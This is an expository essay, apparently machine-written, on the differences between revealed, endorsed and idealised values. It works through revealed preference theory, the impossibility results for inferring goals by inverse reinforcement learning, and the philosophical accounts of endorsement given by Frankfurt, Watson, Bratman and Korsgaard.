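# Revealed, endorsed and idealised values, and their relation to reflective equilibrium

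## What are revealed, endorsed and idealised values?

The phrase "a person's values" can refer to what she pursues in practice, what she stands by after thinking it over, or what she would care about if she knew more and thought better. Philosophers, economists and decision theorists study all three, often under the same name. The three agree for many people on many subjects, and in those cases the ambiguity does no harm.

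Ana's revealed, endorsed and idealised values may differ. She buys chicken every week, but after some careful thought she has concluded that she should eat less meat. She doesn't know what she would think if she fully understood animal minds, including how much a hen feels or whether a cage bothers it. Nobody yet knows whether fuller understanding would strengthen her conclusion or persuade her that eating chicken was never the problem.

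### Desire, preference and value

A desire is a state of mind that goes with acting, feeling and thinking in certain ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea and will typically make herself a cup. If she can't, she feels the urge to, finds the thought of tea pleasant and keeps coming back to it. Theorists disagree about which of these tendencies is essential. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Critics reply that judging something good can also move a person to act, so a theory based only on action can't separate wanting something from judging it good. That distinction matters in Ana's case because she may want chicken and judge it better to eat less of it.

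The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Ana prefers X to Y". Ana can desire both chicken and lentils, but she can't prefer each to the other. Economists and philosophers still disagree about what sort of thing a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson suggested that his colleagues define preferences by choices and drop mental states. Most of them did not go that far, and many philosophers insist that a preference is a state of mind while a choice is an action. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, blames a long deadlock in welfare economics on a failure to notice that the word "preference" has two senses.

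The term "value" is even looser. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, observes that it can serve as a placeholder for many things, including desires and intentions. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a more exact account, with four conditions for valuing something for its own sake. The person believes that the thing is good or worthy, is prone to various emotions about it, experiences those emotions as fitting, and tends to treat facts about it as reasons for acting.

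Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, argues that a person can value something without believing it valuable. His example is Rafael, who thinks professional sport is worthless because the athletes earn too much, the rivalries sometimes turn violent, and the spectators are wasting their time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European Cup, Rafael starts watching matches in pubs and learning about the players. When Germany loses, he is disappointed and thinks his disappointment is fitting, yet he still says that following football is not a worthy pursuit. One could object that Rafael values the excitement of the tournament rather than football. Kubala replies that if Rafael keeps watching and caring after the tournament ends, he probably values football. In the more familiar opposite case, a person judges something valuable, such as the Icelandic sagas, but has no feeling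 for it.

Kubala's argument is persuasive enough to support a working definition: to value something is to have a fairly lasting disposition to act for it, to have feelings about it that seem fitting, and to count facts about it as reasons. This definition allows for values that a person doesn't stand by, as any account of the three layers must.

### The three layers

Revealed values are the values that best explain what a person does, as an observer infers them from her choices. The idea comes from the economists' notion of revealed preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the promise of that notion as being able to derive what people prefer directly from their choices. But the same behaviour can have several explanations. If Ana regularly buys chicken, she may love it, have a tight budget, be following a habit, or have a child who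 refuses everything else. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about someone who puts career before relationships, whose choices look identical whether they come from ambition or from social pressure.

Endorsed values are the values a person has reflected on and stands by. The *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether AI models generalise people's deeper values or their passing tastes, gives a recent working definition. It describes a deep value as "something you want to want upon reflection", such as being just, and contrasts it with a shallow preference, such as liking blue Skittles more than red ones. If Ana had never reflected on meat, she would have had no endorsed value on the subject, even if she had firm opinions about it.

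For that reason endorsed values differ from stated values, which are whatever a person says she values when asked, whether or not she has thought about it. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers. Before she had thought about it, Ana might have told a neighbour that she cared about animal welfare, just because it sounds nice. Now that she has a considered view, she might keep it from her family to avoid an argument. A person's answer is also ambiguous evidence, because we can treat it either as a report of introspection or as another piece of behaviour.

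Idealised values are the values a person would hold under specified better conditions. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi separates a person's actual preferences, which show in choices and statements, from informed preferences, which the person would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. The philosopher Richard Arneson adds that the person would also deliberate thoroughly, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) extends the idea from one person to humanity.

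Idealised values are counterfactual, in that they are attitudes someone would have under certain conditions but may never actually have. Harsanyi accepts that informed preferences are therefore theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. Ana's idealised values depend on which conditions one specifies, so "what Ana would think if she knew more" is incomplete until someone specifies what more she would know. She may already have reached the conclusion that full understanding would give her, without being able to tell. But if full understanding would lead her to give up meat entirely, that wouldn't make giving it up her view today.

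### Why the layers come apart

In an example from Harsanyi, Ron has pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron mistakenly believes that B is, so he prefers B. His informed preference is for A, because he would choose it if he knew the medical facts. He could reflect on his choice calmly and sincerely and still ask for B, because he lacks a fact. The gap is therefore between what he endorses and what he would endorse with better information. This gap is fairly shallow, because Ron wants to get well either way, and the information would change only his ranking of the means. An observer who knew about his false belief could infer from his choice of B that he wants to get well.

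Harsanyi describes a drug addict who knows what the habit does to his health, his work and his family, and who also knows that he enjoys the drug and that withdrawal will be unpleasant. After careful thought, he decides that he would be better off without it, but when the urge comes he gives in. Philosophers since Aristotle have called this weakness of will. The addict's revealed values differ from his endorsed values, and more information would do little to close the gap because he already knows the relevant facts. If an addict weighed the facts carefully and decided to carry on, Harsanyi would accept that as his informed preference, and he expects most dying patients to want to keep taking their painkillers.

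Unexamined convictions cause a different problem. Harsanyi describes people who pretend to have a preference because they think it fashionable or sophisticated, and who may end up convincing themselves. Suppose such a man sincerely says he loves opera, and buys tickets. He has no false beliefs about opera and no weakness of will, but he has never asked himself whether he cares for it, so he has not yet endorsed the preference. Harsanyi calls such preferences spurious and refuses to count them. That seems right for self-deception but too harsh for unexamined convictions in general, since people pick up many attitudes from habit and example, and some of those would survive a closer look. Others would not, such as resentment of a bad teacher, which Harsanyi notes can carry over many years later to a stranger with a similar accent.

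More than one of these diagnoses could apply to Ana when she buys chicken. She may give in at the meat counter, like the addict. She may be following a habit she formed long before she thought about the matter. Or her conclusion may be mistaken because she has misjudged what hens can feel, in which case more information would bring her values closer to those her shopping reveals than to those she now endorses. Idealised values are therefore not necessarily further from revealed values than endorsed values are.

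### Three questions about values

Much of the disagreement about these layers comes from confusing three questions: what a person's values are, how anyone can find out, and which values should guide decisions.

Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, show that what values are is a different question from how we discover them. In their example, Barak was for years an attentive partner to Abby. He worked through tensions, shared her ups and downs and gave weight to her needs. Now he is severely depressed and does almost none of this, yet he says, sincerely, that he still values the partnership. If valuing consists in being disposed to act, feel and deliberate in certain ways, he has probably stopped. If it consists in an underlying mental state that represents the partnership as valuable, he may value it as much as ever, and his old habits were only effects of that state. On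 the second view, behaviour is evidence of a value in roughly the way that a fever is evidence of an infection. Two of Barak's friends could agree about everything he does, says and feels and still disagree about what he values, and more observation would not settle their disagreement. A definition of valuing by dispositions, like the one built from Scheffler's conditions, fits the first view, though a defender of the second could treat the same conditions as symptoms of valuing.

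Some of these values are much harder to find out than others. A till receipt records what Ana bought. To learn what she endorses, we have to ask her and hope that she is candid and knows her own mind. There is no easy way to work out her idealised values from her preferences and circumstances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says of Arneson's version. This makes idealised values hard to use, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about what they are. Similarly, purchases may be easy to record, but that doesn't show that they are what matters.

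Which of these values, if any, should have authority is a further question. Gabriel distinguishes several things an AI system could be aligned with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. He argues that nobody can work out what ought to be done by studying what people do or already believe, because people could be mistaken in either. On this view, Ana could be mistaken in her careful conclusion as well as in what she buys. Harsanyi thinks informed preferences should count in ethics and welfare economics, since actual ones may be badly mistaken. That claim doesn't follow from the definition of an informed preference. Someone could be certain that a perfectly informed Ana would happily eat chicken and still think that Ana as she is now should decide what she buys.

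Words like "true" and "real" make the three questions easy to confuse. Harsanyi says that if an addict wants to quit seriously enough to seek medical help, we must accept this as his real preference. Seeking help is evidence of the wish to quit, the wish is an attitude he has, and calling it "real" adds that it should outrank the craving. A critic could accept the evidence and agree that he has the wish, but deny that it should outrank the craving.

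### Values and descriptions of them

Revealed, endorsed and idealised values are all distinct from descriptions of them. Ana describes her view as "I should eat less meat", which would fit a concern for hens, her heart or the climate, but these concerns would lead her to different choices when buying fish. A preference ordering that places lentils above chicken also leaves out the reason, as Edelman and colleagues point out. They also object to writing values down as free text without committing to what a value is or how it is structured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* makes a similar distinction in moral philosophy between judgments, which express a person's outlook, and principles, which are only candidate representations of it. Ana can therefore be wrong about her values in two ways, by valuing the wrong things or by misdescribing what she does value.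 It is hard to say whether she could ever be certain that she had avoided the second mistake.

The political philosopher John Rawls proposed the method of reflective equilibrium. A person using it compares her considered judgments (those she makes calmly and with adequate information) with general principles that might account for them, and revises either in light of the other. The term also refers to the state she is trying to reach, in which her judgments and principles agree.

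## What do a person's choices show about their values?

Economists have the most developed method for inferring a person's preferences from her choices, though it began as an attempt to do without preferences. By the 1930s economists had stopped treating utility as a measurable quantity of satisfaction. They explained demand by indifference instead, meaning which bundles of goods a consumer would find equally good. At the start of his 1938 paper in *Economica*, Samuelson complained that this reform did not go far enough. He argued that nobody can know by introspection how a consumer's indifference behaves, any more than how her utility does, so even the newest work showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He wanted a theory of demand that rested only on what people buy.

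### The weak axiom

If Ben takes lentils when he could have had chicken, he shows that he likes lentils at least as much. To build a ranking from many such inferences, an economist needs Ben's choices to be consistent in the way the weak axiom of revealed preference specifies. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman states the axiom roughly like this: if a person chooses x from a menu that also contains y, then she never chooses y without x from any menu that contains both. The words "without x" allow for ties, where a person is happy to take either.

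Suppose an observer watches Ben and Carla order many times from every menu that can be made from three dishes, and each person's choice from a given menu never changes.

| Menu | Ben orders | Carla orders |
|---|---|---|
| lentils, chicken | lentils | lentils |
| chicken, fish | chicken | chicken |
| lentils, fish | lentils | lentils |
| lentils, chicken, fish | lentils | chicken |

Ben satisfies the axiom, but Carla violates it because she chooses lentils when the only other dish is chicken, then chooses chicken when fish is also available.

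Let xRy mean that a person picks dish x from some menu that contains dish y. If her picks from all the menus satisfy the weak axiom, then R is a complete and transitive ranking, and she picks exactly the highest-ranked dishes on any menu. R is complete because she has to pick something from each two-dish menu. For transitivity, suppose that xRy and yRz, and that she is offered all three dishes. If she picks z, the axiom requires her to pick y too, since she has elsewhere picked y with z available. If she picks y, she must also pick x, for the same reason. She has to pick something, so she picks x in every case, and since z is on the menu, xRz. A similar argument proves the claim about the highest-ranked dishes.

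Schenone (2023) points out in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* that when the weak axiom fails, either R is not a proper ranking or it is a proper ranking that doesn't account for the choices. The failure alone doesn't show which. In Carla's case, R is a proper ranking but doesn't account for her choices. Based on her orders, R ranks lentils and chicken equally, with fish below both. Someone with that ranking would be as happy with chicken as with lentils from the first menu, but Carla never orders chicken from it.

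Economists don't see shoppers choose from every possible menu. If they see only choices between pairs, a person could choose lentils over chicken, chicken over fish and fish over lentils without violating the weak axiom, since no pair comes up twice. No ranking fits those choices, so with incomplete data economists have to rule out cycles of any length. Sydney Afriat proved the standard result in 1967. As stated in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), a set of purchases could come from a consumer maximising a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it contains no revealed preference cycle with a strict preference in it.

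So Ben behaves as if he were consulting a list with lentils first, chicken second and fish last. An economist can assign 3, 2 and 1 to the dishes and call the numbers utilities, but 100, 7 and 2 would work equally well, because only their order matters. Ben's choices don't show that he has such a list in his head, why the dishes come in that order, or whether he stands by what he chooses. If Harsanyi's addict gives in every time the drug is on offer, his choices satisfy the weak axiom too.

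Carla may not be confused, either. Perhaps she distrusts chicken in cheap restaurants and takes fresh fish on the menu as a sign of a good kitchen. The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of a guest who politely leaves the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. He concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

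An economist could make Carla's choices consistent by counting "chicken where they serve fish" and "chicken where they don't" as different dishes. Hausman warns that if economists may freely redescribe options this way, they can make anyone's choices consistent. Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If we split x into "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z", his cycle disappears. The philosopher John Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. That seems sensible, but it requires an observer to judge what it is rational for Carla to care about before checking whether her choices are consistent, and Samuelson had hoped to avoid such judgments.

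### Romeo's mistake

Hausman's main objection to the theory is that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. At the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo poisons himself because he believes Juliet is dead, when she has only taken a potion that imitates death. He could in fact elope with her, so if choice defines preference, it follows, absurdly, that he prefers death to eloping with Juliet.

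A defender could reply that economists use "preference" as a technical term. If Romeo's relation to death is called preference* and defined by his choices, there is no absurdity, just an unfortunate overlap with the everyday word. Hausman accepts that economists may define terms as they like, provided that they then use them as defined, but he argues that they don't. When Donald Trump won the presidency, shares in private prisons rose sharply because his opponent had proposed closing such prisons. Economists explain the rise by what investors came to believe and by their preference for higher returns. But investors choose shares and cannot choose a higher return directly, so no choice could reveal a preference* for it.

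Game theory raises the same difficulty. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy proposes to Elizabeth and she refuses him. To model this as a game, an economist has to write down how Darcy ranks being accepted against being refused, but only Elizabeth chooses between those outcomes. Many ordinary preferences also concern choices that people never get to make. As *Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008) observes, people can prefer one season to another, or have views about what they would do as emperor of Rome.

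One way to cover such cases is to define preference by what a person would choose if she had the option. Hausman replies that hypothetical choices are no easier to observe than preferences, so this definition gives up the original reason for the theory. It also makes the theory rely on beliefs again. Suppose King Charles had a blue button that kept the United States in NATO and a red one that took it out. Nobody could predict which he would press without knowing what he thought the buttons did.

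In *Taking Preferences Seriously*, a review of Hausman's earlier book on the subject, the economist Decancq accepts the point about Romeo but doubts that it makes much difference to economists' daily practice, since most of their applications hold beliefs fixed. That is a fair defence of demand estimates for breakfast cereal, but it helps less with someone like Harsanyi's Ron, who asks for the wrong medicine because of a false belief.

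Sen adds a difficulty that would remain even if everyone's beliefs were true. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) summarises his essay *Rational Fools* (1977) as distinguishing three motives for acting: self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Suppose Ana leaves the chicken on the shelf one week. She may be saving money for herself, which would be self-interest. She may be sparing herself distress because the thought of a caged hen upsets her, which would be sympathy. Or the thought of the hen may not upset her at all, and she leaves the chicken because she thinks buying it is wrong. Sen would call that commitment, and he holds that it can lead a person to choose against her own preferences and welfare.

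Hausman disagrees with this description. He takes a preference to be a total comparative evaluation, a ranking that includes every consideration the person finds relevant, so if Ana's principle decides the matter, she prefers to leave the chicken. The disagreement is partly about what "preference" means. On either account, an observer who sees only her basket can't tell whether she acted on a principle or an appetite, or whether the purchase made her life go better.

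### Can the theory make room for beliefs?

The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that economists need to know something about what people believe, but she considers this a small concession. Economists need those beliefs to describe a person's options. As Romeo sees it, his options are death and life without Juliet, and he chooses death. Someone who swallows a spoonful of wasabi in the belief that it is avocado has chosen what she takes to be avocado. Thoma asks that the description of the options fit the chooser's beliefs and include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change her choice. With the options described this way, a preference can still be a pattern in choices, and economists needn't take a position on what else goes on in the chooser's mind. Thoma calls this a limited mentalism.

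Thoma's approach lets economists study choice without waiting for psychologists to agree on how people decide, and it applies as easily to a committee or an animal as to a person. Hausman grants that it is more general, but objects that an observer can no longer see the menus people choose from. Suppose Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli, Vincent because he likes it best and Tony because he wrongly believes that his favourite, Pizza Vesuvio, is closed. On Thoma's account the two men have made different choices, although their behaviour looks the same. An observer would normally infer Tony's beliefs from what he wants, but wanting in that sense is the mental state the theory was supposed to avoid.

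Other critics ask which features belong in the description. Carla's menu should record that the restaurant serves fish, and leave out the colour of the tablecloth, because only the fish affects what she orders. The natural explanation is that she cares about the quality of the kitchen and not about the linen, so whoever writes the description is using information about her motives, even if they don't call it that. The same critics point out that a pattern of choices can't explain itself. If Ana's preference for chicken simply is her habit of buying it, then "she buys it because she prefers it" means that she buys it because she buys it.

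These replies refute the claim that preferences are nothing more than choices, but not the weaker claim that choices are good evidence of preferences. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, illustrate the distinction with archaeology. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an economist could have only purchases as evidence and still be trying to learn about something other than purchases. Dietrich and List add that the evidence available to a science tends to grow, and they see no reason to exclude what people say or what physiologists can measure.

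### Planners and rewards

If beliefs and preferences have to be inferred together, an observer might try to infer Ana's by watching her for long enough. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) works out how much an observer could learn this way in the best imaginable case. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program observes behaviour and infers the goals behind it, but the argument applies to any observer.

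One formal model describes a person with three mathematical objects. A policy, π, specifies what she does in every situation she could be in. A reward function, R, represents what she wants by giving each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner, p, represents how she turns what she wants into what she does, including her biases, false beliefs and lapses. Formally, the planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so p(R) = π. An observer knows the whole policy and needs to recover the planner and the reward function that produced it.

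The first part of the paper's Theorem 1 is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The second part, which is true by definition, is that for any planner and any policy it can produce, there is a reward function from which it produces that policy. So even a complete record of Ana's behaviour puts no restriction on what she might want.

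Some ambiguity about rewards is familiar and harmless. Doubling every score, or adding a constant to each, doesn't change the order of Ana's preferences. Another kind of ambiguity disappears if the observer can watch a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity in Theorem 1 is worse because the observer already knows what Ana would do in every situation, so more observation can't remove it.

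An observer who wants to help Ana can't be sure of avoiding a bad result, even with a cautious policy. The regret of a policy is the gap between what it achieves and what the best policy would have achieved, as measured by a given reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who showed that for any policy the helper follows, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose that on some reward function the best meal plan for Ana scores 10 and the worst scores −10, and that no reward function allows a wider gap. A cautious plan that scores 4 has a regret of 6. If the sign of every reward is reversed, the cautious plan scores −4, the plan that used to be worst scores 10, and the regret is 14. The two regrets add up to 20 whatever plan the helper picks, so at least one of them must be 10 or more.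 Since Ana's behaviour is compatible with both reward functions, the helper can't rule out the one on which the plan has the higher regret.

Endless pairs of planner and reward function fit a given policy. Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three that are very easy to construct, which they call degenerate. One pair has a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Another has an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest, and the third has an indifferent planner, which ignores rewards and always returns the same policy.

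| Planner | Reward function | Ana at the meat counter |
|---|---|---|
| greedy | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She likes chicken and chooses well |
| anti-greedy | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes chicken and chooses perversely |
| indifferent | 0 for everything | She has no preference and follows habit |

All of these lead to the same purchases. The greedy reading is less sensible than it sounds, because it covers everything Ana does and so implies that she never makes a mistake. If she leaves her change at the till, she wanted to leave it. On the anti-greedy reading, everything she does is a mistake. Asking her doesn't settle which reading is right, because her answers are part of her policy too. If she always acts against her values, she would also say that she likes chicken when she doesn't.

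### Why simple explanations don't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that we can't rule out the perverse Ana, far-fetched as she seems, by preferring the simpler explanation. Scientists routinely use that preference to choose between rival theories that fit the same data.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Suppose the shortest program for Ana's policy is a million bits long. Given any planner and reward function that fit her, a computer can recover the policy by running the planner on the reward function, which takes perhaps a hundred extra bits of program. So no pair that fits her can be much shorter than a million bits. But a program can also build each degenerate pair from the policy with perhaps a hundred extra bits, so these pairs are about as simple as any explanation of Ana can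 be.

Every explanation of a person's choices also has a negative, which predicts the same behaviour from the opposite rewards. On the sensible account, Ana enjoys chicken, wants to eat less of it and gives in to temptation. The negative reverses all her rewards, and also reverses the planner so that it treats each reward as its opposite. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same. The program grows only by the few bits needed to write "reverse", so a preference for short programs can separate the two accounts by at most those few bits.

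Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture, with informal arguments, that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones. To separate Ana's wants from her errors, an account has to include the size of each error. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need figures like that for every bias in every situation. People also disagree about what counts as an error. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and subjects in a well-known puzzle about gambling disagreed over which answer was rational. An account of Ana's mistakes would therefore contain information about whoever wrote it, in addition to the information in her policy.

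This is the weakest part of the argument. Ana's brain may really contain something like a set of wants and a fallible planner, and the shortest program for her behaviour may work by simulating them. The true account might then be no longer than the degenerate ones. But it would only tie with them, as would its mirror image, so the practical conclusion would still hold.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account of Ana is a single character and every rival takes volumes. Armstrong and Mindermann respond by restricting their results to "reasonable" languages, in which elementary steps such as applying a planner or reversing a sign take little code, but they admit that "reasonable" has no generally accepted definition. In most of science, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because rival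 theories eventually make different predictions. Here the rival accounts make the same predictions about everything Ana will ever do, so no data can offset the advantage a language gives to one of them, and choosing a language to favour the sensible account would assume the answer.

### What has to be assumed

Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they haven't learned from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

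Whether a choice shows a preference or a mistake can depend on what we assume the person wants. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) describes a person who watches a series of coin flips and accepts a lower payout in order to bet that the next flip will differ from the recent ones. She might enjoy betting on changes. But if we assume that she wants more money rather than less, and wants it just as much however the coin lands, then her bets reveal a mistaken belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

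That assumption isn't always safe. Someone who bets on rain may think rain is likely, or she may have more use for money on wet days, when her market stall sells nothing. Decision theorists call the second case state-dependent utility, and Baccelli (2019) describes it as a threat to the possibility of learning beliefs from choices. Baccelli argues that the problem can be solved even when the person can't influence the outcome, as with rain, though the usual view is that it can be solved only when she can. Baccelli also argues that some ways of modelling belief are less exposed to the problem than others.

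Researchers can also design choices to separate people's beliefs from their preferences. *Revealed Beliefs and the Marriage Market Return to Education* reports a survey that asked parents in Rajasthan to make hypothetical choices about their daughters' schooling and marriage, and varied how much each scenario revealed about the future. The parents' answers depend on what they want when a scenario specifies how things will turn out, and also on what they expect when it leaves the outcome open. Comparing the answers lets the researchers estimate both preferences and beliefs, and they prove that this method works in a general setting. Theorem 1 doesn't rule this out because the model restricts the possible planners by assuming that parents choose more or less sensibly given what they believe.

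The most common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is similarly that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If chicken is worth 1 to Ana and lentils 0, she buys chicken about 73 per cent of the time. This assumption rules out the perverse Ana, because people are always more likely to choose the options they value more. But it treats every error as random. If Ana resolves to buy lentils and gives in to temptation nine weeks out of ten, the model's estimate is that chicken is worth about 2.2 more to her than lentils. The more often she breaks her resolution, the more strongly the estimates imply that she never wanted to keep it.

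Owain Evans and colleagues tried to correct for this by building particular biases into the planner, such as giving too much weight to whatever is close at hand, and inferring the biases and preferences together. Such a model could explain why Ana might order lentils on Sunday for delivery on Thursday, but buy chicken when she is standing in the shop. Someone would still have to decide that her choice in the shop is the mistake, since Sunday's order could instead be a pose and the chicken what she really prefers. A later attempt, from 2019, starts with a noisily rational planner and lets it adapt to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann call it promising, but it too relies on the assumption that people are not very far from rational.

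They compare their result to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is", but the comparison fits only in part. If wants are mental states, there is a fact about what Ana wants, and the theorem shows that her behaviour isn't enough to determine it. The theorem also concerns only Ana's inputs and outputs. Evidence about how her brain produces the behaviour might count against the perverse reading, though someone would still have to judge which of the brain's processes are wants and which are obstacles to them, and that judgment looks much more like Hume's "ought".

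Ana is the obvious person to judge whether buying the chicken was a lapse. If she says on reflection that it was, most of us would take her word over a stranger's theory. Armstrong and Mindermann are wary even of people's own judgements, because people are partly blind to their biases and their accounts of their values can change with something as minor as the order of the questions. Anyone who relies on Ana's judgement therefore has to decide which of her judgements to use and how much thought she should have given it first.

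## What makes a value one that a person endorses?

When Ana calls buying the chicken a lapse, she sides with one of her desires against another. The desire she disowns was strong enough to make her buy the chicken, so strength can't be what makes the other one more truly hers. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about what makes a desire a person's own in this sense. Many came to the question through free will, because they wanted to explain how someone like Harsanyi's addict can do what he wants and still act against his will. Their answers also serve as accounts of endorsement.

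### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known answer in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He points out that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. The kind that matters most to Frankfurt is a second-order volition, which is a person's desire for a particular first-order desire to move her to act.

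Harry Frankfurt compares three addicts who have the same physical addiction and can't resist it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything to beat it. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. A record of what the three men consume would not be enough to tell them apart. Yet the unwilling addict can sensibly say that the force that makes him take the drug is not his own, because he has sided with his desire to abstain.

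Frankfurt allows that a person may form a second-order volition capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake. A teenager who admires smokers in films, for example, may want a craving for cigarettes to determine what he does. If an endorsed value is one that a person stands by after reflection, the teenager's volition does not yet amount to one.

David Lewis used a similar idea to define valuing. In *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989), he holds that values are exactly those things that we would tend to value if conditions were ideal. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he defines valuing something as desiring to desire it.

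Frankfurt's second-order volitions concern desires that a person already has, since nobody can want a desire to guide her actions if she doesn't have it. Lewis's definition also covers a violinist who has lost all interest in playing and wishes she still wanted to. It seems right that she still values playing. But the definition also seems to cover Frankfurt's example of a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. He wants to want the drug, but he has no wish to take it and doesn't value it. A defender of Lewis could reply that only desires a person wants to have for their own sake should count, and the doctor wants the craving as a means to helping his patients. That reply excludes the doctor, but perhaps not someone who is simply curious about what a craving is like.

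### Judging, planning and reflecting

Gary Watson thinks that to value something is to judge it good, and that endorsement has little to do with desires about desires. *Free Agency* (Watson 1975) describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The mother doesn't value drowning the child even slightly, because she sees nothing in favour of it. A person's values, on his view, are the aims and principles that she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making for a good and defensible life. Her judgments about what is good can move her to act without any appetite. If a supposed value never moved her, even in suitable circumstances, we would have reason to doubt that she held it.

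Watson also contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One has decided that a celibate life will be the most fulfilling for him, but he thinks that sex has some value and that he is giving something up. The other thinks that his sexual desires are the work of the devil and that he loses nothing by abstaining. Ana could resemble either of them. She may think that roast chicken is good but that hens suffer too much for it, or she may have come to think that her taste for it gives her no reason to eat it.

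Endorsing something probably doesn't always require judging it good. In Kubala's example, Rafael values football while judging it worthless. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Watson himself later conceded that a person may freely do something she doesn't think best because it is fun. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, begins with the experience of deliberately eating a Twinkie and argues that theories of autonomy have conflated two forms of endorsement. Ana might likewise deliberately decide to have the chicken tonight and still dislike being someone who wants it.

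In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), Michael Bratman starts from the observation that people reflect on their motives, make plans, and see themselves as agents who persist over time. He argues that a person endorses a desire when she has a "self-governing policy" in its favour, meaning a standing intention to give it weight when she decides what to do. Someone who wants revenge might have a policy of never treating revenge as a justification for anything, and so may go on wanting it for years without endorsing it.

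This account works well for choices that judgment doesn't settle. A review of Bratman's *Structures of Agency* mentions Sartre's story of a young Frenchman who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. He may have no view about which is better, but if he adopts a policy of giving the Free French more weight, then according to Bratman he values them more. The reviewer is less sure about a parent who believes that the welfare of two other children matters more than her own child's, but gives her own child's more weight. That is ordinary parental love, yet a policy that conflicts with one's own belief about what matters more seems irrational. Bratman could borrow a reply from Frankfurt (2005), who argues in *Taking Ourselves Seriously* that people can recognise many things as valuable and reasonably take no interest in them, because those things don't fit into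 their lives. How much something matters and how much a particular person should care about it would then be separate questions.

Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, treats endorsement as a test for every motive. She imagines a lawyer whose rich client has died, leaving his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a more recent will that leaves the money to a nephew who will spend it on beer and comic books. The lawyer could easily suppress this will. She would disapprove of herself, but she believes that people disapprove of such acts only because they usually do harm, and this one would do good. So she sets her disapproval aside. Korsgaard asks why the lawyer should stop reflecting there. The lawyer now feels inclined to do whatever is useful, but that is just another inclination, and she can ask whether it gives her a reason to act. For Korsgaard, a desire is a reason only if the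 person can endorse acting on it when she reflects, which Kant tests by asking whether she could will the principle behind the act as a law.

Korsgaard connects the result to a person's sense of who she is. In Byrd's example, someone can protect a vulnerable person by lying to a Nazi, and the more she sees herself as a protector of the vulnerable, the more strongly she will feel obliged to lie. McDonald objects that Korsgaard's theory leaves too little room for responsibility for wrong or imprudent acts. Endorsement raises a similar worry. If a motive has to pass the correct test to count as endorsed, nobody can endorse a bad value. Korsgaard's best reply may be to distinguish the test a person has applied from the one she should have applied. On this view, the lawyer who stops at usefulness does endorse suppressing the will, though she should have kept reflecting.

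### What endorses the endorsement?

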